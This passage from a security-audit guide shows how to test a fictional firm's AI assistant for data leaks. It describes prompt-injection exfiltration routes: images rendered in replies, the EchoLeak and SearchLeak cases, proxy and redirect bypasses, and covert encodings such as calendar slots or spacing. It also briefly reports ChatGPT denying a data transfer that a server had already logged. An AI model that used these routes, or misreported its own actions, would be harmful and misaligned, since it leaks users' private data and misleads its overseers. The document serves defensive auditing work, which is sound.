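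A redirect needs its own entry because the browser checks the new address less strictly. According to W3C, since Level 2 of the specification, the browser ignores the path in a rule when it checks an address reached by redirect. Suppose a firm permits images from its own website and from one folder on a shared storage service. The browser refuses a direct request for another company's folder on that service. But if the firm's website has a page that redirects visitors to any address, the browser accepts requests redirected through that page to any folder on the service.

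A proxy is a server that fetches something on behalf of another machine. If a permitted host acts as a proxy for any address it receives, the browser only makes a request to that permitted host. The proxy then makes a second request, which the page's rules don't cover. Only the proxy's own settings, or the network rules around it, can stop that second request.

Some firms run a proxy so that employees' browsers never contact outside servers directly. Reddy and Gujral suggest one that accepts only signed addresses, which expire after a set time. The protection this gives depends on which addresses the firm's code signs. If Fernhill's code signed every image address in a reply, it would also sign the one containing the contract price.

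### The entry for Fernhill's rendered reply

The original list had a single entry for the rendered reply. The reviewer splits it up, because images and links have different triggers and different restrictions. Here are the two entries as they stood on 5 October, before the developers changed anything:

| Field | Images in the reply | Links in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The employee's browser | The employee's browser |
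| Trigger | Display of the reply | A click |
| Destination | The firm's own servers and an image-hosting service | Any web address |
| Who controls the destination | The firm, and anyone with an account at the hosting service | Anyone |
| Capacity | About a thousand words per image, with no limit on the number of images | About a thousand words per click |
| User visibility | A picture or a broken-image symbol, with the address hidden | The link's text, and the address if the employee points at it |
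| Restriction | The page's image rule | None |
| Evidence | Rules received with the live page, display code | Display code |
| Available record | The address in the API log if content logging is on, the company proxy for office traffic, the hosting service's log | The address in the API log if content logging is on, the company proxy for office traffic |

Embedded pages need a third entry, which matches the one for images except that the destination can be any web address and there is no restriction.

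Browser reports and proxy logs have the gaps described earlier, so only the hosting service's log would be certain to show that an image's full address had arrived.

### Checking the inventory against MITRE's catalogue

Reviewers can look for gaps by taking attacks that others have already found and checking whether the inventory contains the equivalent sources and channels.

MITRE's ATLAS lists the image route as AML.T0077, *LLM Response Rendering*. In this technique, an attacker gets the model to include private information in a reply, and the user's program hides that information when it renders the reply. The definition covers both Markdown and HTML. A reviewer who tested only Markdown images would have missed Fernhill's embedded pages, which a reply can create only through HTML.

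A related technique, AML.T0086, covers data that leaves through an assistant's tools, as with Fernhill's invitations. MITRE lists sending email, creating or changing documents, updating customer records, and generating images or videos.

The catalogue is more useful for finding these channels than for closing them. In the data MITRE published in July 2026, eight of the 37 mitigations, including logging tool calls and asking the user for confirmation, are linked to AML.T0086 (exfiltration through tool calls). None is linked to AML.T0077 (response rendering). A firm that chose its safeguards from those links would protect the calendar but not the reply, even though browser content rules exist to close that channel.

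### EchoLeak and SearchLeak

EchoLeak and SearchLeak are two flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers disclosed a year apart. Both sent private data out through an image in the reply, with a Microsoft service as the intermediary:

| | EchoLeak (2025) | SearchLeak (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the instruction | An outsider's email | The question text inside a link |
| Sources of private data | Mailbox, files, SharePoint sites, Teams chats | Mailbox, calendar, SharePoint and OneDrive files |
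| Channel | A link, or an image in the reply | An image in the reply |
| User's part | Asking Copilot a question | Clicking the link |
| Trusted intermediary | SharePoint or Teams | Bing |
| Vendor's fix | A change on Microsoft's servers in May 2025 | A patch, under the reference CVE-2026-42824 |

The Aim Labs report on EchoLeak, which Willison summarised, describes several versions of the attack. In the first, Copilot's reply contained a link that the user had to click, and in a later version it contained an image that the browser loaded automatically. An inventory with one entry for "the reply" would have recorded the same trigger for both.

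Aim Labs also published the list of hosts from which Copilot's page could load images. Eleven of its 29 different entries permit every subdomain of a site. Aim Labs found that two services on the list, SharePoint and Teams, would fetch an outside address. The SharePoint route worked only if the user had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, whereas the Teams route needed no action from the user. The reviewer would need to list the two routes separately to record that difference.

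Willison called the Teams address an open redirect, but Aim Labs describes a Microsoft server that made the request itself, as do Reddy and Gujral. With a redirect, the browser would have checked the attacker's address against the list of allowed addresses and refused it. The only ways to stop a request from Microsoft's server were to shorten the list or change the service.

According to Reddy and Gujral, customers didn't have to do anything to receive the fix, and Copilot now also strips some links and images from incoming outside content. In a table of which defences would have stopped which steps, they favour strict browser rules and signed proxies over filters on the reply's format. They worked only from public information and ran no experiments, so the table is reasoned opinion.

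A customer's reviewer probably couldn't have marked this route as open. Anyone can read the page's image rules, but they don't show what each permitted service does with an address, and Aim Labs found out only by examining the services one by one. An honest entry for the Teams domain would have listed its onward destinations as "unknown", which would at least have kept the reviewer from marking the route as closed. According to Aim Labs, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers.

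**SearchLeak.** The data-security company Varonis discovered that a link to Copilot's search page could contain the text of a question, and that Copilot acted on the text as soon as the user opened the link (*SearchLeak*, 2026). An outsider could therefore write what Copilot treated as the user's own message.

That affects Fernhill's source table, where the reviewer had marked the user's message as closed to outsiders. If Fernhill's address can also carry a question, that entry changes to open, and the number of combinations rises from 36 to 4 × 4 × 3 = 48.

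Microsoft had a safeguard that turned dangerous HTML in replies into harmless text, but only once the reply was complete. Copilot displays its replies as the model writes them, and Varonis found that the browser requested the image before the safeguard ran. A reviewer who read the safeguard's code without checking when it ran would have recorded it as a restriction, even though it ran too late to prevent the request. Varonis recommends cleaning the text as it is displayed.

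The image request went to Bing, which the page's rules permitted. Bing's image search accepts the address of a picture and fetches it, so Bing's server delivered the data to the attacker. `bing.com` was already on the list Aim Labs published a year earlier. A reviewer who checked every domain on that list after EchoLeak would have come to Bing and had reason to ask whether it fetched addresses supplied by strangers. Varonis now advises security teams to ask this about every domain they permit.

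Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical and has patched it. Varonis doesn't describe the fix, so customers can't tell from its report whether Bing still fetches addresses this way or whether Microsoft closed the route at an earlier step.

Fernhill's reviewer checks the firm's own servers for the same weakness. The public website has a program that resizes pictures for phones. It fetches a picture from any web address and returns a smaller copy. Without the hosting service, the image rule permits only the firm's servers, but this program runs on one of them and would have sent the contract price to any address. The reviewer adds an entry with the web server as the sender and its outbound log as the available record. The developers then limit the program to pictures that the firm stores.

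## The case for testing the running system

The reviewer's entries describe Fernhill as it was on 5 October. Engineers who favour testing prefer to use the assistant as employees do and record what it reads and sends. A test covers the version, settings and browser in use on the day it is run.

Documentation can lag months behind a product. In *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, Willison (2026) reported in January that OpenAI had greatly extended the environment where ChatGPT runs code, letting it install software packages and download files from the web. He could find no documentation of these features. He learned of the download tool when its name appeared in the working ChatGPT displayed for a question about air quality in Los Angeles. A reviewer who relied on OpenAI's documentation would have left that tool out of both inventories.

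Customers can't read the code of a hosted component, but they can observe some of its effects. Willison had ChatGPT download a file from a web server whose logs he could read. The log showed the name of the requesting program and a network address in Microsoft's Azure cloud, so he knew the request had come from a server rather than his own computer.

Parts that look safe separately can also fail when combined. A tester watching the browser's traffic could have caught SearchLeak's image request without working out from the code that Copilot's safeguard ran too late.

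### Setting up a safe test

Testers have to keep real data and other people's systems out of the test. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an evaluation that Irregular, a security-testing company, ran on OpenAI's models. Irregular meant to isolate the test from the internet, but a misconfiguration left it connected. The fictional target's name happened to match a real domain, and the model broke into the real website.

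Fernhill's auditor could prepare like this:

1. Get written permission from the firm and check the terms of each outside provider. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that six of nine model providers restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that may discourage independent evaluation.
2. Create a test employee with an empty mailbox, a test folder and no memory notes. Give the account the same tools, settings and software version as the purchasing clerk's, but no access to real contracts or colleagues' mail.
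3. Register a new web domain and set up a server there, the collector, whose logs the auditor can read. Open an outside mailbox to receive invitations.
4. Try to open a real contract from the test account, and confirm that the attempt fails.
5. Request a page from the collector by hand, and confirm that the request appears in its log.

The collector's domain shouldn't be on any of Fernhill's allowlists, because a request that reached an allowlisted domain would show only that Fernhill lets permitted traffic through.

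The test account can't match the clerk's in every respect. Fernhill searches 45,000 documents for the clerk but only a handful for the test employee, so a test document will rank higher than it would in normal use. The auditor can add a few hundred harmless documents about pumps and deliveries to make the search more realistic.

### A canary in each source

A canary is a unique, harmless marker that an auditor places in a source, so that its later appearance shows where data travelled. The auditor uses a different canary for each source and then asks questions that should retrieve it:

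| Source | Test item | Canary | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | An email from an outside address about a pump order | Order reference TARN-6182 | "What's the reference for the Aldwick order?" |
| Shared documents | A one-page contract in the test folder | Contract number FELL-3907 | "What's Aldwick's contract number?" |
| Web pages | A product page on the collector | Model number BECK-2745 | "Which pump does Aldwick list on its website?" |
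| Memory | A note saved in an earlier conversation | Project code GILL-8014 | "What's my project code?" |
| Staff directory | The test employee's job title | A title that includes SCAR-5526 | "What's my job title?" |

Each canary is a code that an employee might ask for, so a correct answer would have to copy it exactly. If the auditor put a random string at the bottom of a page, the model would probably leave it out of its answer even after reading it.

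Before planting anything, the auditor asks all five questions once. Fernhill should answer that it can't find the information. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a similar control for systems that answer from a fixed collection of documents. It includes 18 questions that none of the documents answer and counts any attempt to answer them as a failure, even a correct one, because the answer must have come from the model's memory. A model is very unlikely to guess TARN-6182, but it might guess a delivery date, so the control matters most when the canary is an ordinary fact.

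If Fernhill answers "TARN-6182", the auditor knows that mail from outsiders reaches the model's input. The auditor can use the same canaries to check other fields in the source inventory. The auditor deletes the email and asks again, to see whether Fernhill still finds it in the bin. A second test employee, who has no access to the test folder, then asks for the contract number. If Fernhill gives it, the search isn't applying the first employee's permissions properly.

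Firms can also use canaries as a permanent alarm. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) proposes adding meaningless marker strings to retrieved passages just before the application sends them to the model. If a marker appears in the output, the software treats it as a sign that someone is extracting the documents. These markers don't test retrieval, because the software adds them after the passages are retrieved.

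### Watching servers, tools and the browser separately

Each observation point covers only part of the traffic:

| Observation point | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound log of the application server | Page fetches and calls to the provider and connectors | Requests from the provider's network or the browser |
| Records of the calendar and other tools | Invitations and messages as sent | What the recipients' systems do with them |
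| Network capture on the test laptop | Images, embedded pages and connections that scripts open | Requests that servers make |
| Log of the collector | Each request that arrives there, with its sender's network address | Data that went anywhere else |

Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, captured the network traffic of ten popular browser extensions that add an AI assistant, and separated requests to each extension's own servers from requests to other companies. One extension, Merlin, sent its own servers what the user had typed into web forms, including a social security number on a tax website, and sent the user's questions to Google Analytics. A log of model calls wouldn't contain the transfer to Google Analytics, because that request doesn't go to the model provider.

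The captures record only traffic on the user's computer, so they wouldn't show whether an extension's own servers passed the data to someone else.

Suppose the capture on Fernhill's test laptop shows a similar transfer. Whenever the page fails to draw a diagram, it sends the text of the reply to an outside error-reporting company. The developers had allowed that company's host in the page's rules, and the reviewer had noted it as "diagnostics" without asking what the page sent there. The reviewer now adds it as an output channel.

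An auditor who checks only the replies can miss most of the leaks inside a system. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested single agents and groups of agents on tasks that involved private data, using five models released in 2024. In 41.7% of 4,979 runs, the final answer was clean, but private data that the task didn't require had reached another agent or a shared memory. Those were about six in ten of the runs with a leak. The researchers count internal sharing as a leak even if the data never leaves the system, so these figures don't measure exfiltration.

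El Yagoubi and colleagues also compared detection methods. An exact search for canaries raised no false alarms but found only 8% of the leaks. Much of the private data in the scenarios contained no canary, and agents often paraphrased it. When they added searches for structured data, such as card numbers, and a language model that compared meanings, they found 93% of the leaks and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless passages. Fernhill's auditor should therefore read some of the captured traffic as well as search it for codes.

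### Testing each output channel

For most channels, the auditor can leave the model out of the test. The developers give Fernhill's page a prepared reply that contains an image hosted on the collector. If the collector logs a request from the test laptop, the channel is open. The result doesn't depend on how the model responds, so the auditor can learn a lot from one trial. The same method works for embedded pages, citations and diagrams.

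The auditor tests the other channels by asking for something ordinary:

- For web requests, the auditor asks Fernhill to open a page on the collector.
- For invitations, the auditor asks Fernhill to invite the outside test mailbox, then compares the invitation that arrives with the one Fernhill proposed.
- For memory, the auditor has Fernhill save a canary in one conversation and asks for it in another.
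- For stored material, the auditor has Fernhill save a document containing a test image and opens it in every program that employees use for such documents.

Customers of a hosted assistant can't supply a prepared reply, but they can openly ask the assistant to display an image from their own server. If the model declines, the test doesn't show whether the page would have loaded the image.

The auditor tries complete routes, such as one from the mailbox through the shared documents to the reply, only after these tests. The test email contains a harmless instruction, and the only "private" data it can reach is a canary. The collector should keep running for several weeks afterwards, because a saved document or a diagnostic log may load an image days later.

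### What a result proves

If the collector receives an image address containing FELL-3907, text from shared documents can leave through the reply. A vendor's assurance that this can't happen is then wrong, at least for that account on that day. The auditor still doesn't know which control failed, how often the transfer would succeed, or whether anyone has used the route against the firm.

The auditor first needs to rule out other explanations. Many companies' mail systems automatically open links in incoming email to check for malicious sites, so they could visit the collector without Fernhill's involvement. The auditor distinguishes these visits from Fernhill's by using a new canary for each trial, comparing the time and source network address of each request, and sending one test email without asking Fernhill anything.

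A negative result has several possible explanations. The search may not have retrieved the test item, the model may have ignored the instruction, a filter or network rule may have stopped the request, or the request may have left from a place that nobody was observing.

If the separate tests of sources and channels have already shown that Fernhill can quote the test email and that the prepared reply loads an image, the remaining explanations are the model's response and any filter on its text.

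Willison tried to get ChatGPT's download tool to request an address that contained data from the conversation. The tool refused because the address hadn't appeared in the conversation before. He concluded that the tool was probably safe, but wondered whether it would withstand an experienced security researcher. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a different route out of the same environment, which OpenAI finished closing on 20 February 2026. It also describes a demonstration in which ChatGPT denied sending data that the researchers' server had already received. Willison's test covered only the download tool, so it couldn't have revealed the other route.

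### The Silent Egress experiment

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, measured how often a planted instruction makes an assistant send data out, and how often the displayed answer gives any sign of it. Their assistant used qwen2.5:7b, a small model with about 7 billion weights, and ran entirely on the researchers' own machines. In each run:

1. The user asked the assistant to summarise a web page.
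2. The software automatically fetched the page and put its title, description and text into the model's input. A dummy secret was already there.
3. An instruction in the page told the model to send the secret to a server that the researchers controlled.
4. That server recorded any request that arrived.

The researchers put the instruction in four different parts of the page, sent the assistant there directly or through redirects, and tried a plain attack and a less conspicuous one. They ran each of the 16 configurations 30 times.

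Data got out in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%, though the abstract gives about 89%). The plain attack worked in 238 of 240 runs and the less conspicuous one in 185 of 240. In 95% of the successful attacks, the displayed answer was harmless, so checking the answer would have missed them. In 120 control runs with ordinary pages, the server received nothing.

These figures are evidence against checking only the displayed answer, but they don't show that the attack would have been absent from an API log. The model sent the data by calling a web request tool, and a log with full content would have included the proposed call and its address, though the auditor would still have had to look for it.

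The researchers then compared defences on one configuration, with 30 runs for each:

| Defence | Runs in which the model tried to send data | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Standing instruction to ignore commands in web pages | 20 | 20 |
| Tags that mark outside content as untrusted | 30 | 30 |
| Both the instruction and the tags | 17 | 17 |
| Allowlist of domains | 30 | 0 |
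| Filter for suspicious addresses | 25 | 0 |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 7 | 0 |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0 | 0 |
| All of the above | 0 | 0 |

The allowlist gave the clearest result. The model tried to send data in all 30 runs, and the allowlist stopped every attempt. This supports the reviewers' principle that a control should sit outside the model. The test was easy, though, because the researchers deliberately chose a destination that no reasonable allowlist would include. They warn that real attackers may go through a permitted site, as in EchoLeak.

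The evidence for the filters is weaker. The address filter blocked addresses containing certain suspicious words, and the collection address printed in the paper contains one of them. A filter that inspects finished requests shouldn't affect how often the model tries to make one, yet attempts fell to 7 under one content filter and 0 under the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking text while the filter was active, which would require the model to have some sign that the filter was there. Until someone explains the low counts, they are weak evidence of what such filters would catch.

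One of the paper's secondary measures is also inconsistent. For the less conspicuous attack, the paper reports sensitive data in the first request in 26.3% of runs, but within the first three requests in only 15.8%. By the paper's definition, the second figure can't be lower than the first.

The 89% figure can't be applied to Fernhill. The researchers describe their set-up as favourable to the attacker: the secret was directly in the input, the standing instructions were minimal, and the software didn't clean the page's text. In Fernhill, the search would first have to retrieve a contract. But the researchers also used simple instructions, and they argue that larger models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably, though they didn't test any. The experiment shows that an assistant can leak data almost every time while its answers look normal, but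 not how often a particular product would.

### How much 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the auditor tries one complete route 300 times and the collector receives nothing. If each trial leaks with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of 300 clean trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For n trials,

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

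The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 trials, the bound is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, 300 clean trials in a row would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the leak rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons reporting operations without complications. They pointed out that a complication absent from a series can still happen. The first row of the table applies to each successful defence in Silent Egress, because 30 clean runs alone can't rule out a leak rate of 9%. The better reason to trust the allowlist is that the researchers know how it works.

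The bound applies only to the conditions of the test. Fernhill's auditor used one model version, one account, one browser and one set of test emails. The leak rate in the phone app could be 100%, and 300 trials in a desktop browser wouldn't reveal it. The trials also give no bound for untested channels and don't show how many channels are missing from the inventory.

It is also hard to make the trials independent. If the auditor sends the same email 300 times and the mail system's spam filter discards it each time, the auditor has only repeated one observation. Varying the wording, the question and the time of day helps, but real attackers reuse wording that works rather than choosing it at random. Even without this selection, an attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

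Auditors can err in either direction when they combine results from several routes. If an auditor runs 300 trials, spread evenly over ten routes, and finds no leaks, the average leak rate over those routes is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The bound for any single route is 9.5%, because each route had only 30 trials.

If each of the ten routes has 300 clean trials of its own, adding the ten bounds gives 10%, which is far too pessimistic. The chance of seeing no leaks on any route is about e^(−300 × s), where s is the sum of the ten leak rates, so the joint bound on s is only about 1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also warns that the rule's pessimism compounds when people combine several of its bounds.

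### Drift between the reviewed and the deployed system

Test results also go out of date. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Work on 9 July 2026, and at the end of August Willison (2026) wrote that the company had been "furiously iterating on it ever since". A customer who tested the product in its first week would have tested a different version from the one employees were using by September.

Abraham and Bucknall use the term "silent update" for a change that affects users and that the provider does not disclose. The change may be to the model itself, the standing instructions, the retrieval settings, the available tools, the safety filters, or the rules that decide which model answers a request. Many of these changes do not show in the model's name. DeepSeek, for example, has used the name `deepseek-chat` in its API since May 2024 for several successive versions of the model.

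They examined the public documentation of nine model providers:

- All nine gave their models dated or numbered identifiers.
- Five documented an identifier that customers can use to stay on one fixed version.
- Two published a central list showing which version each general name currently refers to.
- None published enough for an outsider to verify that the model being served was the one in its safety evaluation.

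One researcher did the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence, so readers could dispute individual scores, but the last finding held up when the researchers searched for counterexamples. Fernhill's developers should choose a fixed version of the model if their provider offers one. This protects them only against changes to the model, and they have to trust the provider to keep it fixed.

### Changes that should trigger a new review

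Abraham and Bucknall propose that a provider should disclose or re-evaluate a change if it adds a capability, measurably changes the system's behaviour, or replaces a component. Fernhill's firm can use similar triggers, but it doesn't have to repeat everything each time:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new connector, shared mailbox or folder | The source's entry, its canary test and every combination that includes it |
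| A new tool, or a new description for an old one | Entries in both inventories and the channel test |
| A new host in the page's rules or the network rules | The entry for that host, including its redirects and proxies |
| New display code, or a phone app | Every test of images, links and embedded pages |
| Wider permissions or a different access identity | The test with a second employee's account |
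| A rebuilt index or new search software | The tests of retrieval, deletion and permissions |
| A new model version or new standing instructions | The tests of complete routes |

Switching to a new model doesn't change the conclusions of the architecture review, because the reviewer already assumed the model might do anything with its input. If the page still blocks outside images, it blocks them for the new model too. But test results that depended on the old model ignoring an instruction are no longer valid.

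The firm also needs a regular schedule, perhaps monthly, for changes that nobody reports, such as the nightly export of customer complaints.

### Comparing configurations automatically

A program can check most of the table's triggers every night:

1. When the review ends, the program saves a baseline. It includes the page's rules as a browser receives them, the permitted network destinations, the connectors and their permissions, the model's identifier, the software version, and hashes of the tool descriptions and standing instructions.
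2. Each night, it collects the same information from the live system.
3. It sorts each list, so that a mere change of order doesn't count as a difference.
4. It reports what the live system has that the baseline lacks, and the reverse.

Comparing the live list of permitted hosts with the baseline shows which hosts someone has added or removed. An added host could give data a new route out, so the reviewer should hear about it the same day. Removing a host may break something, but it rarely makes a leak easier.

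The program has to read the live system rather than the files where developers keep the intended settings, because the two can differ, as they did for Fernhill's image rule.

The firm can run the comparison before release for changes that it controls. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes "compatibility gates", automatic checks that block any update that fails a safety or performance standard until someone has reviewed it. A firm can apply such a gate to its own releases and to any model version it chooses to adopt, but it can only detect a provider's unannounced update afterwards.

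One way is to compare behaviour. *RADE* (2026) defines a drift statistic for two consecutive versions of a system:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here x is a request, and g_t(x) is the type of outcome that version t produces, such as an answer or a refusal. For Fernhill, the types could be "no outside request", "request blocked" and "request sent". Suppose the auditor keeps 200 test questions, runs them before and after an update, and finds that the type of outcome changed for six. The estimate of D is 6/200, or 3%, and the auditor examines those six. Replies vary even without an update, so the auditor should also run the old version twice to see how much difference to expect by chance.

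*RADE* recommends a fixed set of questions plus a fresh one for each update. It also warns that D misses changes in content when the type of outcome stays the same. If Fernhill used to send Kelder invitations with a blank description and now includes the contract price, both count as "request sent". Searching the invitations for a canary would reveal the difference.

A cheaper method can monitor a hosted model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply, together with the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest tokens. These numbers fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compare averages from two periods:

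S = (1/m) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here, m is the number of different tokens, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average values for token i in the earlier and later periods. To judge whether S is unusually large, the test repeatedly shuffles all the samples into two random groups and counts how often the groups differ by at least S. If this rarely happens, the model or the system that runs it has probably changed.

Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They estimate that hourly checks of one endpoint would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices. But many providers don't supply the probabilities these checks need. On OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers' models, only 23% of the reachable endpoints returned them.

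When these numbers change, the firm knows to rerun its tests, but not what caused the change. The cause may be new model weights, new standing instructions or just different hardware. The method would also miss a new search tool at the provider if the reply to "x" stayed the same. The configuration comparison would miss an allowed domain that had expired and passed to a new owner. Fernhill's nightly program should therefore look up the registration of every outside domain on the allowlists, and the monthly canary tests should include the provider's hosted search.

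## Whether an inventory can be complete

Each pass over Fernhill has turned up a channel that the previous one missed. The live page's rules revealed the image-hosting service, the trace of the output revealed embedded pages, and the network capture revealed the error-reporting company. Critics of architecture review expect this to continue. They argue that a reviewer can call a transfer impossible only after considering every route, and that nobody can know a list of routes is complete.

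Reviewers can respond to the criticism by searching more systematically and estimating how much they have missed. They can also make the system refuse anything that isn't in the inventory, which addresses more of the criticism, but only where some component enforces the refusal.

### The confinement problem

The dispute predates language models. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The program needs the data to do its job, but the customer wants to be sure it can't pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson pointed out that the customer can tell from wrong answers that a program does its job badly, while a leak generally leaves no sign. An assistant that follows a planted instruction is like this program, and the attacker is like its owner.

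Some of Lampson's examples are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can open. Others are harder to think of:

- **The bill.** The owner has to receive a bill for the program's work, and the program can encode data in the amount.
- **A file lock.** Some systems don't let anyone write to a file while another program has it open for reading. The program opens the file or leaves it closed, and the owner learns one bit by trying to write to it.
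- **The load on the computer.** The program alternates between heavy and light work, and the owner's own program, running at the same time, measures how much it slows down.

Lampson used the term "covert channels" only for channels that nobody intended to carry information at all, such as a program's effect on system load. Designers naturally list what they built for communication, so a list of intended channels would include a file and perhaps a bill, but not the load.

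Lampson believed that a system had a large but finite number of channels, and that someone had to list them all and block each one. He also doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. His own list contained the possibilities he could think of.

AI agents have many such channels. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) lists ways to hide data in an ordinary-looking message to a permitted destination. An agent can use invisible characters, lookalike letters from another alphabet, the order of fields in structured data, or the timing of its messages. For example, an invitation from Fernhill to Kelder could encode another supplier's price in the number of spaces after each full stop.

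### Kemmerer's shared resource matrix

In 1983 Kemmerer, in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, proposed a systematic search for channels of this kind:

1. List every attribute of every resource that more than one party can use. A file's size and its lock need separate rows, because a program may be able to see one and not the other.
2. List every operation in the system as a column.
3. Write M where an operation can modify an attribute, and R where it can reference the attribute, meaning that it can learn something about it.
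4. Add indirect references. If one operation reads something that another operation modifies, the first may also learn about whatever the second one read. Repeat until no new entries appear.
5. Examine each row that has both an M and an R. The sender must be able to change the attribute, the receiver must be able to detect the change, and the two must have some way to coordinate.

Suppose Fernhill's firm plans a public booking page where suppliers can see when a purchasing clerk is free. The page shows only free and busy times, without the titles of appointments. Fernhill can already add appointments without guests to the clerk's calendar, and the reviewer had considered these harmless because nobody outside the firm receives them. Part of the matrix looks like this:

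| Attribute | Fernhill adds an appointment without guests | An outsider opens the booking page |
|---|---|---|
| Contract price | R | R (indirect) |
| Appointment's title | M | |
| Free and busy times | M | R |

The title is safe because outsiders can't see it. The free and busy times have both marks, so they could form a channel. Fernhill may also have read the contract price before choosing the times. If so, the times give the outsider an indirect reference to the price.

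To use this channel, an attacker emails the clerk an instruction to encode each digit as a pattern of appointments, then checks the page. If the page shows two working weeks in half-hour slots, with 16 slots a day, it can carry at most 160 bits, minus one for each slot filled by the clerk's real appointments. A six-digit price needs about 20 bits.

The page isn't live yet, so the developers can change the design to show only times the clerk has entered by hand. Kemmerer recommended building the matrix early for this reason, and rebuilding it as the design becomes more detailed.

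Kemmerer's worked example was a small file system with eight operations. Five of its attributes had both marks, and two of those were potential channels. He also reported on a real design, a secure front end for a network. Its fastest channel could have carried 5,000 bits per second under ideal conditions, though 20 was typical. The designers then blocked the channels or reduced their capacity.

Kemmerer wrote that the matrix increases confidence but doesn't guarantee that a reviewer has found every channel. It misses channels that use an attribute nobody listed. A matrix built from a design document also misses channels that exist only in the code. In the file system, for example, the design set no limit on how many programs could read a file at once. Real software has a limit, and a program that reaches it causes an error that another program may notice. Even with a full matrix, a reviewer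 needs imagination to decide whether two parties could coordinate.

The UT Austin lecture *Detecting Covert Channels* states that the matrix works for storage channels but not for timing channels. Kemmerer did find a timing channel with the matrix, but only after adding a clock to it and applying separate criteria.

A reviewer also learns less from the indirect references for an assistant than from those for a file system. The model's output may depend on anything in its input, so almost every private source gets an R in the outsider's column. The reviewer learns more by asking what Fernhill can change that an outsider can observe.

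Computer scientists still teach the matrix as one method among several, as in UC Davis' *Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026). Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987) applied the matrix and another method to the design of a secure Honeywell computer, then compared the channels each method found. Fernhill's firm can similarly compare the channels that two reviewers find.

### Estimating what two reviewers missed

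Two reviewers independently list Fernhill's output channels. They count each kind of displayed content, each tool and each log separately, so their lists are longer than the original list of four. The first reviewer finds 18 channels and the second finds 15. Twelve are on both lists, so together they have found 18 + 15 − 12 = 21 channels.

The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 18 channels, or two-thirds. If the second reviewer also found two-thirds of all the channels that exist, then 15 is two-thirds of the total:

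N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 18 × 15 / 12 = 22.5

Here n₁ and n₂ are the two reviewers' counts, and m is the number of channels they both found. The estimate suggests that both reviewers missed the same one or two channels.

Biologists developed this method, capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. Software engineers adopted it to estimate how many defects remain in a document after several people have inspected it. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, explain the assumptions, which for Fernhill are these:

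- The set of channels stays the same. If the developers add a connector between the two reviews, the reviewers are counting different systems.
- The reviewers work independently.
- Every channel is equally easy to find. One reviewer may be better than the other, but neither may find some channels more easily than others.

The reviewers must also recognise when they have found the same channel. If one writes "images in the reply" and the other writes "Markdown rendering", someone comparing the lists carelessly would count two channels. Missing two of the twelve matches would raise the estimate to 18 × 15 / 10 = 27. Channels are harder to tell apart than animals, so the reviewers should agree beforehand whether, for example, two permitted domains count as one channel or two.

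The assumption that all channels are equally hard to find is the least realistic. Suppose Fernhill has 30 channels. Each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each of 16 easy ones, such as invitations, and a 20% chance of finding each of 14 hard ones, such as a diagram that an outside service draws. On average, each reviewer finds about 17 channels, and about 13.5 appear on both lists. These figures are close to the ones above, but they give an estimate of about 22 channels, eight fewer than the true total.

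In general, if either reviewer has probability pⱼ of finding channel j, the estimate tends towards

(Σ pⱼ)² / Σ pⱼ²

This estimate equals the true number only if all the probabilities are the same, and otherwise it is lower. A channel that neither reviewer could find has probability zero for both, so it adds nothing to either sum. If both reviewers read only Fernhill's code, the provider's servers could have ten more channels and the estimate wouldn't change.

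Briand and colleagues tested the estimates in software inspections by comparing them with the actual number of defects in real requirements documents. The methods tended to underestimate, and they were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors; Fernhill has two. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* reports that individual estimates can be far too high or far too low.

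Researchers disagree about how well experience can correct the bias. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, concluded that adjusting for experience improved the estimates. Briand and colleagues tried a different correction, based on the size of the error in other inspections. They found that it had theoretical limits, and their data confirmed this.

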